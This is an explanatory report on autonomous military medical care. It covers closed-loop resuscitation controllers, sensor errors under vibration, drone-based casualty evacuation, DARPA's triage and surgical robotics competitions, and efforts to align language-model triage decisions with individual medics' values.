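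Snider, Vega and colleagues (2024), in *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller using whole blood*, set the target at an average arterial pressure of 65 mmHg. That is deliberately modest, because doctors often keep the pressure of a bleeding patient low until they have controlled the bleeding. Rodgers, Berard and colleagues (2024), in *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, explain the cycle. ARC gives 100 ml in the first minute and sees how far the pressure rises. It then aims for a rise of 6 mmHg a minute:

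infusion rate = desired rise per minute ÷ rise per millilitre given

Suppose a casualty's pressure is 40 mmHg and the first 100 ml brings it to 50. Each millilitre has raised it by 0.1 mmHg, so the pump should run at 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 ml a minute. A minute later the pressure is 55, slightly below the expected 56. The patient is responding a little less, at 5 ÷ 60 = 0.083 mmHg per millilitre, so the rate goes up to 72 ml a minute. The cycle repeats until the pressure reaches 65, when the pump stops. (The real controller fits a line through its readings, so its rate should change more smoothly than in this example.)

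Snider and colleagues started with 15 anaesthetised pigs. Three died while the researchers drained their blood, before ARC started. ARC brought the other 12 to the target pressure with whole blood in about two minutes on average, then held them there for two hours, mostly with salt solution. It overshot by an average of 14%, to about 74 mmHg. The team considers overshoot much less of a concern than low pressure. That seems right for these pigs, because the researchers controlled the bleeding with a pump and had stopped it. But the extra pressure could worsen bleeding in a soldier with a torn abdominal vessel.

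The weakness of ARC's formula is that it gives more fluid the less the patient responds, up to a cap set by the designers. If each millilitre raises the pressure by only 0.02 mmHg, the formula calls for 300 ml a minute. This problem appeared when the team bled the pigs again and treated them with salt solution alone. Some pigs could not reach the target without excessive fluid, and one had a cardiac event during the treatment. The protocol had the team lower the target if pressure in the large veins near the heart rose too high, which they did for two pigs. ARC had no such rule and would have kept giving fluid.

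Drugs that tighten the blood vessels could help such patients. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, evaluated ten controller configurations for giving these drugs, but they used a bench platform, not animals.

### When the vehicle shakes

In the example above, the true pressure rose from 50 to 55 mmHg after 60 ml of fluid. If vibration makes the monitor show 51, the fluid appears to have raised the pressure by only 1 mmHg, and the formula gives a rate of 360 ml a minute, five times the correct one. If the monitor shows 65, the pump stops while the patient is still in shock. The first reading is off by only 4 mmHg, well within the 10 mmHg that Rodgers and colleagues count as acceptable for a blood pressure device. Fitting a line through several readings and capping the rate both reduce the effect, but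 neither removes it if the vibration continues.

Studies disagree about how badly movement affects sensors. *Lightweight physiologic sensor performance during pre-hospital care delivered by ambulance clinicians* (2015) found some error in nearly every recording of blood oxygen, heart rate and breathing rate, although for most patients it affected a fairly small part of the oxygen recording. Movement shifts blood in the veins, which carries less oxygen, so the oxygen sensor tends to read too low. The effect is worse when little blood is reaching the skin, as in shock. *Impact of Helicopter Vibrations on In-Ear PPG Monitoring for Vital Signs* (2026) found that vibration made no significant difference to vital signs from an optical sensor in the ear, but its participants sat upright in a simulator with a shaking seat. Getting accurate readings is much harder when a casualty is in shock and lying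 in a tracked vehicle that is crossing shell craters.

*Wearable Sensors Incorporating Compensatory Reserve Measurement for Advancing Physiological Monitoring* lists three common remedies. Engineers can improve the signal at its source, add a motion sensor and subtract the movement from the signal, or have the software grade every heartbeat and discard the bad ones. Discarding beats leaves gaps, so the controller needs a rule for handling them. In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) consider it acceptable to rely on the last reading during a very short gap but hazardous during a long one. They recommend limiting how fast the dose can change and switching to a more cautious mode when the signal deteriorates. After ReFit's drug pump kept running without a pressure signal in one of the travelling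 pigs, Pinsky and colleagues revised the software to address the missing alarm and made the connections more secure.

More complex software does not necessarily handle a poor signal better. Felippe and colleagues describe an automated drug system that clinicians used with a finger sensor. When its designers made it respond to the trend in blood pressure as well as the level, its typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, apparently because it was responding to noise in the signal.

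A line into an artery gives the best blood pressure signal, but few soldiers could insert one in a trench. Rodgers and colleagues therefore tested ARC and a second controller, on five pigs each, with only one pressure reading a minute. Both controllers kept the pressure from falling more than 5 mmHg below target at least 95% of the time. However, the readings came from an arterial line, which the team sampled less often to imitate a cuff. The real cuffs, on the pigs' tails, were within 10 mmHg of the true pressure only 54.5% of the time, and they failed most often at low pressures. Cuffs should work better on a human arm, though they are less reliable at very low pressure there too.

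The team also trained a neural network to estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse sensor. The network always produced a reading, but in one of the two test pigs its readings were acceptably accurate only 23.7% of the time. This may be more dangerous than a cuff that fails, because software can easily sound an alarm for a missing reading but may not detect a plausible wrong one.

### In hospitals and in a mock evacuation vehicle

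The best results in people come from operating theatres and intensive care. In the studies that Felippe and colleagues reviewed, patients had low blood pressure less than 2% of the time when a machine controlled their norepinephrine, compared with 12% to 26% under manual control. This is good evidence that a machine can hold blood pressure steadier than a busy clinician can. But clinicians supervised these patients, and the systems with the best results read pressure from an arterial line. In one early system that used a cuff, staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering spoiled the readings.

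The US Army is studying how this kind of help affects medics during evacuation. USAARL's *Study Recruitment Flyer* (2026), from the Army's aeromedical research laboratory, invites combat medics to treat simulated patients in a mock CASEVAC vehicle using an infusion pump and a ventilator, with support from autonomous control algorithms and remote telemedicine. Researchers planned to have nine medics each complete three 30-minute scenarios in random order, so that they could compare both kinds of support with ordinary care. The random order matters because medics are likely to improve with practice.

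The researchers chose a target of 100 mmHg for systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat. They planned to measure how quickly the medics reached it, how far the pressure strayed from it, how many other tasks the medics completed, and how much they trusted the equipment. Data collection was due in summer 2026. The Army has published the design and predicts faster care and a lighter workload. A dry run in February tested the procedures but produced no research data. Even an excellent result would be weak evidence for unattended evacuation, because every scenario has a medic aboard to notice when something looks wrong.

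### Europe's patient box

iMEDCAP, an EU-funded project with 24 partners in nine countries, has tried to connect all the stages of evacuation without a medic on board. It demonstrated its system on 12 June 2026 at Vigorous Warrior, a NATO medical exercise in Estonia. HeliOps (2026), an aviation magazine, calls the result a "fully autonomous chain", and Unmanned Systems Technology (2026) likewise reports that the reconnaissance drone located the casualty autonomously. The German armed forces' own account, the Bundeswehr's *The future of tactical casualty evacuation* (2026), describes much more human involvement.

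The search uses two drones. One looks for body heat, and the other uses radar to detect the small chest movements of breathing, even through body armour. Staff then decide whether to send THeMIS, a tracked UGV carrying an enclosed stretcher called the patient box. THeMIS navigates with two laser scanners and a motion sensor, so it can keep going when satellite navigation is jammed. It also changes its route as new information arrives from the reconnaissance drone.

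A robotic arm inside the box moves along rails above the casualty. It can position an autoinjector or a device for relieving a tension pneumothorax, and move a body scanner, a camera and other sensors over the casualty. A separate tourniquet can tighten on a remote command. At the casualty collection point, the whole box moves to Grille, an electric drone with a range of 50 kilometres.

| Step | Who or what controls it |
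|---|---|
| Finding the casualty and checking for breathing | Trained staff, who fly both drones remotely |
| Sending the vehicle | Staff at the patient evacuation coordination centre |
| Driving | THeMIS, which plans and changes its own route |
| Loading and unloading the casualty | People on the spot |
| Monitoring | Sensors in the box, which send readings automatically |
| Invasive treatment | The equipment in the box, but only after a remote specialist starts or confirms each procedure |
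| Flying to a treatment facility | Grille, which the Bundeswehr describes as fully autonomous |

The Bundeswehr's photograph of treatment shows a dummy in the box. The Bundeswehr's account does not report treating a living patient, or how often the arm placed a device correctly. A dummy can show that the arm reaches the chest, but it is much weaker evidence that the arm can find the gap between two ribs on a man who is sweating, struggling for breath and being jolted over rough ground. The system also assumes that the casualty has already had first aid from himself or a comrade.

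Christoph Jänig, an anaesthesiologist at the military hospital in Koblenz that leads the medical side, is fairly cautious about the result. In *Unmanned Autonomous Systems in the Context of Medical Evacuation During LSCO* (2026), he calls it a proof of concept and notes that some of its technologies are more mature than others. His open questions still include whether the box should treat a patient by itself after it loses its link.

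Jänig also reports that the drone's payload limits the equipment. Grille can lift 175 kilograms. A soldier in body armour, a stretcher and a monitor might weigh about 135 kilograms, which leaves around 40 for the box, the arm, the other sensors and the batteries. Beely describes a portable intensive care kit, with a ventilator, pumps and a lung support device, that weighs about 40 kilograms without fluids or drugs. Designers may therefore have to choose between equipment that treats the patient and the robotics needed to use it without a medic.

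### Robots that stop bleeding

Keeping up a patient's blood pressure can keep them alive longer, but bleeding from a torn vessel in the abdomen still has to be stopped. DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025) offers about $32.4 million for robotic systems that can, without a surgeon, find a bleed in the abdomen or pelvis and stop it for at least 48 hours in large animals. The robot may work from inside the blood vessels or enter the abdomen through small openings.

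The main difficulty is finding the bleed. Handheld ultrasound can detect blood in the abdomen but cannot show where it is coming from, so a surgeon normally has to look. DARPA's idea is that software could locate the source by combining several kinds of measurable signal that bleeding produces. The robot must then seal the bleed without cutting off too much of the body's blood supply. Blocking the aorta, the body's main artery, would stop many bleeds, but it may permanently damage organs after about 90 minutes.

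A MASH robot would still need a medic next to it. The medic may position the robot, change its tools and give blood, and teams can assume that somebody has already made the openings it needs. But the software has to find the bleed and decide whether and how to treat it. The answers to bidders in DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (2025) allow the system to guide the medic through manual tasks, but not to rely on the medic for surgical decisions. In iMEDCAP, by contrast, nobody is beside the patient and a human approves every invasive procedure.

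The programme lasts 36 months and full proposals were due in November 2025, so it is unlikely to finish before the end of 2028. It excludes bleeding in the chest, injuries that kill within half an hour, and research on human subjects. The teams will build a laboratory demonstrator but will only design the portable version. DARPA will judge them on how quickly they stop the bleeding and how much blood the animal loses before then, while a separate government study covers survival.

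*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest recent results in autonomous surgery. A robot trained on recordings of human operators carried out a key stage of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. The organs were dead and outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The structures the robot had to find were also known in advance, whereas a shrapnel wound could be almost anywhere and may have destroyed the usual landmarks.

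DARPA is trying to speed up this research with a competition. According to its *Surgical* page, it is offering $3.5 million in prizes for robots that can assist a trauma surgeon, carry out critical tasks alone, or learn a new task from a few examples. Applications closed on 30 October 2026, and the scored event runs from 20 to 26 March 2027, so there are no results yet. DARPA's eventual aim is "infinite" surgical capacity, though robots that assist surgeons would come first.

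### Is a machine better than nobody?

The case for autonomous treatment is that the casualty may otherwise get none. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people with an untreated tension pneumothorax die before they reach a medic, that a needle would reduce this to 20%, and that using the needle on someone without the condition kills 5%. The needle then saves more people than it kills whenever the chance that the casualty has the condition is above about 7%. In a hospital, a doctor would want to be much surer, because he could take another minute to listen to the chest. If there is no doctor and the patient is dying, more casualties would die if the machine waited for near certainty.

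That argument only works if the machine's estimate of the probability is roughly right. Low blood pressure and a fast pulse can come from bleeding, but also from a tension pneumothorax or an injured heart. ReFit treats shock caused by lost blood or slack blood vessels, and Pinsky and colleagues acknowledge that other causes need separate treatment. If a soldier had a tension pneumothorax, ReFit could keep giving him salt solution and norepinephrine while the pressure in his chest killed him. A medic might notice his swollen neck veins and change the treatment. ReFit's method of judging how much fluid a patient needs is also less reliable when the patient breathes without a ventilator, as many casualties do.

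Unnecessary treatment is also a risk. DARPA reports that in the wars after 2001, more than 10% of patients evacuated with suspected internal bleeding in the torso turned out not to have it. A robot that operated because of an initial suspicion alone would give these patients surgery they didn't need.

More sensors would help catch these mistakes, as would a remote doctor checking the diagnosis while the link holds. But adding automatic treatments also creates more ways for them to interfere with each other. For example, anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, and a fluid controller might respond by giving more fluid when the patient needs less anaesthetic. Snider and colleagues saw blood pressure and the response to fluid change as staff adjusted the anaesthetic. The 2026 programme of the MHSRS, a US military medical conference, included a safety analysis of blood transfusion and anaesthesia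 under separate, uncoordinated controllers. A program that supervises the others might prevent such conflicts. *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* explores this approach for fluids and a self-tightening tourniquet.

Beely advises medics to always focus on the patient, because "the equipment will lie to you". An unattended machine must rely on the equipment alone. It can still be worth using if the likely alternative is death, particularly for adjusting fluids after a medic has stopped the visible bleeding and connected the lines. But it needs a limit on the total dose and a rule to stop when the patient isn't responding. ARC had no such stopping rule, and the researchers had to supply it.

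## How well can machines find and assess the wounded?

An automatic pump is useful only after somebody has found the casualty and worked out roughly what is wrong with him. Robots can now do part of this from a few metres away. They are fairly good at finding people in the open and moderately good at detecting visible injuries, but they mostly cannot identify internal bleeding. The best evidence comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in November 2026. Its published results do not show whether medics save more people with the robots than without them.

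### What a robot can sense from a distance

A drone usually searches first. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania drone with a colour camera for daytime and a thermal camera for night. Software detects people in the images and calculates their positions on the ground from the drone's position and tilt. If it detects somebody within two metres of a person it has already recorded, it treats them as the same person. This keeps one casualty from appearing on the map repeatedly, but it could also merge two soldiers lying side by side. Neither camera can see through a roof or rubble, and a cover that hides a soldier from enemy thermal cameras also hides him from the rescuers' drone.

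A ground robot then drives up and stops, because the next measurements need a steady sensor. Its radar bounces radio waves off the casualty's chest and measures the small changes in distance as he breathes, much as one of iMEDCAP's search drones does. The heartbeat also moves the chest, but far less. The Pennsylvania robots record for 10 to 15 seconds, and any other movement can mask the signal.

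A ten-second recording makes breathing hard to judge. Somebody who breathes 12 times a minute takes two breaths in that time, so miscounting by one changes the estimate by six breaths a minute. The software has to measure the rhythm of the breaths as well as count them. A dying person who gasps once every 20 seconds may not breathe at all during the recording, and the robot could classify him as dead.

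The team also tried to measure the pulse by video. Blood absorbs green light, so skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat, and software can look for that rhythm in about 300 frames. This works indoors on a clean, still face, but Hughes and colleagues found it unsuitable for the competition, where people moved and the light changed. It would probably work even less well on battlefield casualties, because dirt and blood cover the skin and shock reduces blood flow to it.

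To recognise wounds, the robots photograph the casualty and pass the pictures to a vision-language model, a program trained on images and text. It can report a missing leg or a bloody sleeve, and describe the person so that a medic can find him. But it cannot report a wound hidden under his body or armour, and the competition did not allow robots to touch anyone.

The last test is whether the casualty responds to speech. The robot plays an instruction through a loudspeaker, such as to open the eyes or move, and records the response. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) allow two attempts before the casualty counts as unresponsive to speech. A fully conscious soldier may fail because an explosion has deafened him or because he does not understand the language. Near an enemy position, he may also have good reason not to respond to a loud robot.

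None of these methods detects internal bleeding directly. The competition's definition of severe haemorrhage covers only bleeding visible outside the body, or blood on at least four body regions. This is a serious gap because most of the fatal bleeds in the US combat data were in the trunk, where many dangerous wounds probably show little blood. The rules also give anyone who can walk the lowest evacuation priority, the same as the dead. A soldier with a small hole in his side and a litre of blood in his abdomen might still get up when the robot asks him to, and could then be given that priority.

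### Filling the gaps with probabilities

Robots often get only some of these readings, so their software has to estimate the rest. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes how Carnegie Mellon University's team, Chiron, did this at the 2024 event. The team used a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that the software updates as evidence arrives. Three emergency medicine specialists supplied the rules. For example, an amputated leg almost always causes severe bleeding, so the network gives that link a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. If the camera shows a missing leg but the blood detector finds nothing, the network can still report severe bleeding.

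The researchers compared the robots' results with and without the network on 20 casualties, each with nine signs to assess.

| | Detectors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Signs assessed, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Correct assessments | 25 | 96 |
| Correct, as a share of all 180 | 14% | 53% |
| Correct, as a share of those assessed | 46% | 56% |

Most of the rise from 14% to 53% came from the system answering more often. When it gave an answer, it was right only slightly more often than before. The clearest example is head wounds, which the detectors never reported on. The network still gave an answer for 19 casualties and got 15 right. It may have done this largely by assuming that most people had uninjured heads, which would raise its score but miss the people with head wounds.

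The system located 19 of the 20 people. The network was right about breathing distress in 16 of 19 cases, but about severe bleeding in only 12, when tossing a coin would get nine or ten right on average.

### The events of 2024 and 2025

DARPA held the first two events at a disaster training site in Perry, Georgia, with actors and mannequins as casualties. In 2024, teams sent drones and ground robots through a simulated battlefield, convoy ambush and aeroplane crash. According to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, teams had 20 to 30 minutes per course, had to stay at least a metre from each casualty, and did not yet have to report where the casualties were. DARPA did not require full autonomy until the second year.

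DART, a drone-based system from the research organisation Battelle, came first in both 2024 and 2025. The table shows selected results from DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. The 2024 scores appear to average each team's best two runs, while the 2025 total adds two runs under a different points system, so scores from the two years are not comparable.

| Team | 2024 score | 2025 aeroplane crash | 2025 night ambush | 2025 total |
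|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 92.5 | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 73 | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84 | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| Chiron | 62 | 176 | 181 | 357 |

DARPA's published results do not include the maximum possible score, so they don't show how close any team came to it. The best guide for 2024 is Chiron's own analysis, which covers points for injuries, breathing distress and alertness. The team scored 61 of 132 points (46%) in one run and 45 of 108 (42%) in another, and placed fourth out of 11.

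The 2025 event was harder. The courses had smoke, darkness and casualties who could walk about or get worse, and teams had to report each person's location. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page, a perfect first report on one casualty earned 25 points, and speed could add up to eight more. Teams could also earn points for noticing that a casualty's condition had changed. DART's 536 points in the aeroplane crash were therefore equivalent to about 16 perfect first reports with the full speed bonus, but the score cannot be converted to a percentage without the number of casualties.

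DART scored far more than any other team at the crash site, but at night it finished behind RoboScout, Coordinated Robotics and a student team, UAS-DTU. Performance at night matters for military use because Ukrainian units prefer to evacuate the wounded after dark.

The scoring rewarded guessing. Wrong answers lost no points in 2024, so a blank was never better than a guess. In 2025 a correct answer on severe bleeding earned four points and a wrong one lost two. A robot that tossed a coin would gain one point per casualty on average, and answering raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above one in three. For a medic, "can't tell" would often be more useful than a guess, because it would prompt him to go and look.

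### The 2026 final

The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, won the $1.5 million grand prize. It had come third in 2024 and second in 2025, when it also won an award for finding the most casualties, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the winning scenario as a tornado that had just hit an outdoor market, leaving 54 casualties. Some were trapped in basements and collapsed buildings, some were slumped over in cars, and others wandered around asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

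Before the main contest, DARPA tested the parts of the job separately in four "gates", each scored from 0 to 100:

- **Finding:** locate casualties within 15 minutes.
- **Rapid triage:** sort them within five minutes into urgent bleeding, urgent airway trouble, non-urgent and walking, non-urgent and not walking, or dead.
- **Detailed assessment:** report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority.
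- **Vital signs:** measure heart rate to within five beats a minute and breathing rate to within three breaths.

The finding score rewarded speed and subtracted half a casualty for each false alarm. DARPA's software checked the count every five seconds:

score = 100 × sum of (casualties found − 0.5 × false alarms) ÷ (total casualties × number of checks)

A team whose robots find every casualty can still score about 67 if they don't find them immediately. For example, if they find all 20 casualties at the five-minute mark, the team has a full count for only the remaining two thirds of the run. If the team also reports four false casualties at that moment, its count drops from 20 to 18 and its score to 60.

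The rules required full autonomy in assessment but only partial autonomy in movement. The software had to find, diagnose and sort casualties by itself, without using the internet, and operators could not mark a casualty on the screen or correct a category. They could still drive or fly the machines for part of the time. To reach the main contest, a team's robots had to move autonomously for at least 60% of each run through the first three gates. RoboScout's system was therefore autonomous in the sense that it assessed people without human help, but a person may have steered it for up to 40% of a run.

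The four best teams went on to the human-machine teaming lane, in which medics worked alongside the robots. Drones entered first, and the medics followed ten minutes later, with the casualties' locations and conditions on a smartphone. Actors and mannequins with life-threatening injuries each had a set time to "die" unless a medic reached them early enough to treat them. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights:

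| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties treated in time | 20% |
| Machines locate casualties quickly | 25% |
| Machines sort casualties quickly | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priority | 15% |
| Correct choice of casualties for the first vehicles | 15% |

A team also received 15 extra points if its machines moved autonomously for at least 60% of the run, which raised the maximum score to 115. That bonus was worth as much as treating three quarters of the severely injured in time. Two teams could therefore score the same even though one saved many more simulated lives.

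This lane is the closest the challenge came to measuring whether robots help medics, but the rules include no run by medics alone, so there is nothing to compare the teams' results with. The drones also had ten minutes to search before the medics arrived, and no casualty's condition changed during that time. That is fair if an ambulance would have taken ten minutes anyway, but it overstates the drones' benefit if a comrade was already there and could have started checking people at once.

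As of late November 2026, DARPA's results page still had no scores for the final. Even with scores, finding out how many lives the robots save will require running the same scenario with and without them, using similar medics assigned at random. It would also be useful to know whether medics trusted the robots too much and walked past people the software had labelled stable.

### Predicting who needs treatment

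DARPA imagines triage in two stages. Robots would first point medics to the most urgent casualties. The medics would then attach sensors to people who have to wait, so that software can alert the medics if someone needs a life-saving intervention. A separate data competition tested the second stage. Teams wrote programs that used anonymised records from trauma centres to predict which patients needed these interventions.

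In 2025 each program ran three times, once with detailed health records, once with basic records and once with vital signs alone. The winning team, MSAI, scored 25.87, 25.99 and 25.53. Removing the records barely changed its score, which is encouraging because nobody will have them on a battlefield. Coordinated Robotics came second, and its score fell slightly more, from 26.40 to 24.40. As the highest-placed team without DARPA funding, it won $300,000, according to DARPA (2025).

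These scores also have no published maximum. Two teams scored exactly 16.67 in all three runs, most likely because their programs gave every patient the same answer. If so, 16.67 is roughly the score for a program that cannot tell patients apart. The best programs clearly scored higher, but the scores don't show how many patients they would have missed.

The data competition used real injuries, a big advantage over actors. However, its patients had all lived long enough to reach a trauma centre, where staff had connected them to proper monitors. The software would get much worse data from a soldier in a trench with one loose sensor.

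### What actors and mannequins cannot show

An actor playing a casualty can wear fake blood, gasp or pretend to be confused, but his pulse, blood pressure and skin temperature remain those of a healthy person. A robot can therefore pass the test by recognising fake blood, even if it cannot recognise shock. DARPA's emphasis on visible bleeding makes sense for a competition, because make-up artists can simulate it and judges can agree on it, but it means that high scores are evidence only of how well robots assess visible injuries.

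Actors also cooperate. In the vital signs test they would hold still for up to 30 seconds if a robot asked, and in the detailed assessment they could tell the robot where they were hurt. Some real casualties would do the same, but those most in need of help often could not. Mannequins, by contrast, are unlike living people in that their plastic skin does not change colour with a heartbeat and they do not wander off.

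Rusiecki and colleagues had to take their probabilities from experts because they found no suitable public data on mass-casualty incidents. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a system that combines drone video with body-worn sensors. The system recognised people's actions with 85.7% accuracy. Its developers also lacked realistic data on injured bodies, so they had to use simulated ones. Recognising that someone is lying down or crawling is useful, but it doesn't prove that they are wounded, since a tired soldier may do both.

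The robots on DARPA's course in Texas also didn't come under fire. DARPA gave them a wireless network and relied on satellite positioning to keep them inside the course. In Ukraine, Russian jamming stopped the Mavic drone from helping for most of the November rescue, so a system that finds casualties reliably in Texas could do much worse there.

### What the mistakes would cost

Suppose that 10 of the 54 casualties in the tornado scenario need immediate care. A triage tool has 85% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 85% of the people who need immediate care, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 90% of those who do not. These are invented figures, and rather better than Chiron's results on severe bleeding in 2024. On average the tool makes these mistakes:

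missed casualties = 10 × 0.15 = 1.5

false alarms = 44 × 0.10 = 4.4

It flags about 13 people, of whom a third can safely wait. These false alarms take up medics' time. DARPA's category for urgent bleeding covers people who need help within five minutes, so a medic who makes two unnecessary visits could reach the next casualty too late to save them. In a war, a false alarm may also send a medic across open ground under enemy drones to treat an injury as minor as a broken wrist.

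A miss is usually worse for the person concerned. If a single medic spends one minute on each casualty and visits all 54 in random order, someone who needs immediate care waits about 27 minutes on average. With the tool, he visits the flagged people first. The urgent casualties it flags wait six or seven minutes, but the one or two it misses wait about 33, longer than they would without the tool, because they are among the 41 people at the back of the queue. The average wait for all ten urgent casualties still falls to between 10 and 11 minutes.

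Medics can reduce that harm by checking the unflagged casualties again, and a robot can help by marking its uncertain assessments. Designers can also set the tool to flag people on weaker evidence. If this raised sensitivity to 95% but cut specificity to 75%, the tool would miss one urgent casualty in every two such disasters and raise 11 false alarms in each. The average wait would rise slightly, to between 11 and 12 minutes, but far fewer urgent casualties would be at the back of the queue.

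The final's scoring gives little guidance on which setting is better, because in the rapid triage test a team got the same penalty for calling a stable man urgent as for calling a bleeding man stable. Few medics would weigh those mistakes equally. Before the robot sets out, somebody has to make a value judgement about how many false alarms to accept for each missed casualty.

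## Who should decide which casualty is helped first?

Even if a robot assesses everybody correctly, several people may need the only medic or the only place on the vehicle. Choosing who gets help first is a harder value judgement than weighing false alarms against missed casualties.

How each casualty will fare with and without care is a medical question. It has a right answer, even if nobody at the scene can know it, and better sensors improve the estimate. But they do not settle whom to help first when the medic cannot help everyone. That is a value choice, and two competent people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about it.

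### Two casualties and one medic

Suppose a medic has time to treat only one of two men. The figures are invented, and everyone involved accepts them.

| | Chance of survival if left | Chance of survival if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant with a chest wound | 5% | 35% |
| Private with a bleeding groin | 50% | 90% |

If the medic treats the private, the expected number of survivors is 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95. If he treats the sergeant, it is 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85. A medic who wants the most survivors therefore treats the private. One who thinks the person closest to death has the strongest claim treats the sergeant instead, and neither has made a clinical error.

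Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe presenting medical staff with this kind of choice. One scenario shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. People who score high on what the team calls "volume of life" favour the casualty more likely to survive, while those who score low favour the one in more critical condition.

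The NATO definition of triage, quoted in *AMedP-1.10*, already favours the private, because it gives the purpose of sorting casualties as care "of the greatest benefit to the largest number". The US Army's "expectant" category covers people so badly hurt that only complicated and prolonged treatment would improve their chances. Whether someone is put in it depends on the number of casualties as well as the injury, so on a quiet day the same patient might go straight to surgery.

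Some military writers would change the order. Butler (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations*, describes "situational triage", which puts soldiers who can return to duty soonest ahead of those who need immediate care to live. The sergeant and the private might then both wait while the medic straps up a gunner's sprained wrist.

### How In the Moment copies a person's judgement

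DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to build software that can make these choices. The programme announcement, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), calls for "human-off-the-loop" (fully autonomous) decision-making. DARPA accepts that trusted experts will disagree and that there is no answer key, so it judges the software by how closely it resembles a trusted person.

The researchers first measure that person's decision-maker attributes, which are tendencies in how someone resolves hard choices. They record the person's answers to a series of short scenarios, each designed to bring out one tendency. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. That was too many for their experiments, so they asked fewer and used statistics to spread the answers into a smooth curve, which shows both which way a person leans and how consistently.

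The next step is to tune a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to match the profile. In the method that Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes, the model does not pick the casualty directly. It rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target:

distance = size of the gap between an option's rating and the target

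Suppose the model rates "treat the private" at 0.9 for saving the most lives and "treat the sergeant" at 0.2, and the machine chooses the option rated closest to the medic's own score. For a medic who scores 0.8, the distances are 0.1 and 0.6, so it chooses the private. For a medic who scores 0.3, they are 0.6 and 0.1, so it chooses the sergeant. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) points out that the model can rate the options once and reuse the ratings for any target. The value choice is then a single number that a lawyer or a senior medic can inspect, but that is also very easy to change.

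A cruder method is to describe the desired tendency in the model's instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has injured a thief and the person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse, and the untuned model treated him first. When the researchers set it to high "moral desert" and left the injuries unchanged, it treated the other person first because he had more "moral merit".

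Tuning by instruction was unreliable when Ravichandran and colleagues tried it on four language models, using scenarios from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). In one scenario, six wounded people arrive at a field hospital, and the medic can treat three and must leave the others to an inexperienced soldier. The tuned models picked the option that matched the target 66% to 75% of the time on average. The untuned models scored about 50%, which is what a model would score if it gave the same answer whether the target was high or low. The models were fairly small, and a current one might do considerably better.

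To score alignment, the researchers compare the machine's pattern of decisions with the person's. Cohn and colleagues used a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × sum of P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

P is the person's pattern, Q is the machine's, and M is the average of the two. A lower divergence means better alignment. In a simplified case with two options, suppose a medic chooses to save the most lives 80% of the time. A machine that also does so 80% of the time has a divergence of zero, one that does so half the time scores about 0.07, and one that does so 20% of the time scores about 0.28.

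Finally, medical staff review decisions from several unnamed decision-makers, without knowing which decisions came from software, and report how much they trust each decision-maker and which they would delegate to. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defence ministry's science laboratory (Dstl), describes a version of this test at two British bases in October 2025. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI.

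### What the 2026 results found

In results presented in 2026, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested four attributes:

| Attribute | How far a person... |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | puts patients first or last according to their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | favours patients with closer ties to his own military unit |
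| Personal safety | protects himself when triage becomes dangerous |
| Search or stay | goes looking for more casualties instead of treating the ones he has found |

The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, most of them combat medics, and reports results for 64. The tuned AI matched its targets significantly better than the untuned baseline on all four attributes. Alignment also correlated with trust, at .22 when the team tested one attribute at a time and .23 when it tested several together. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

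The relationship with trust is real but weak. A correlation of 0.22 means that measured alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² ≈ 0.05), with the rest due to other factors or noise. DARPA's preliminary targets for this relationship were 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. Those targets used a slightly different statistic, but the results still look well short of them.

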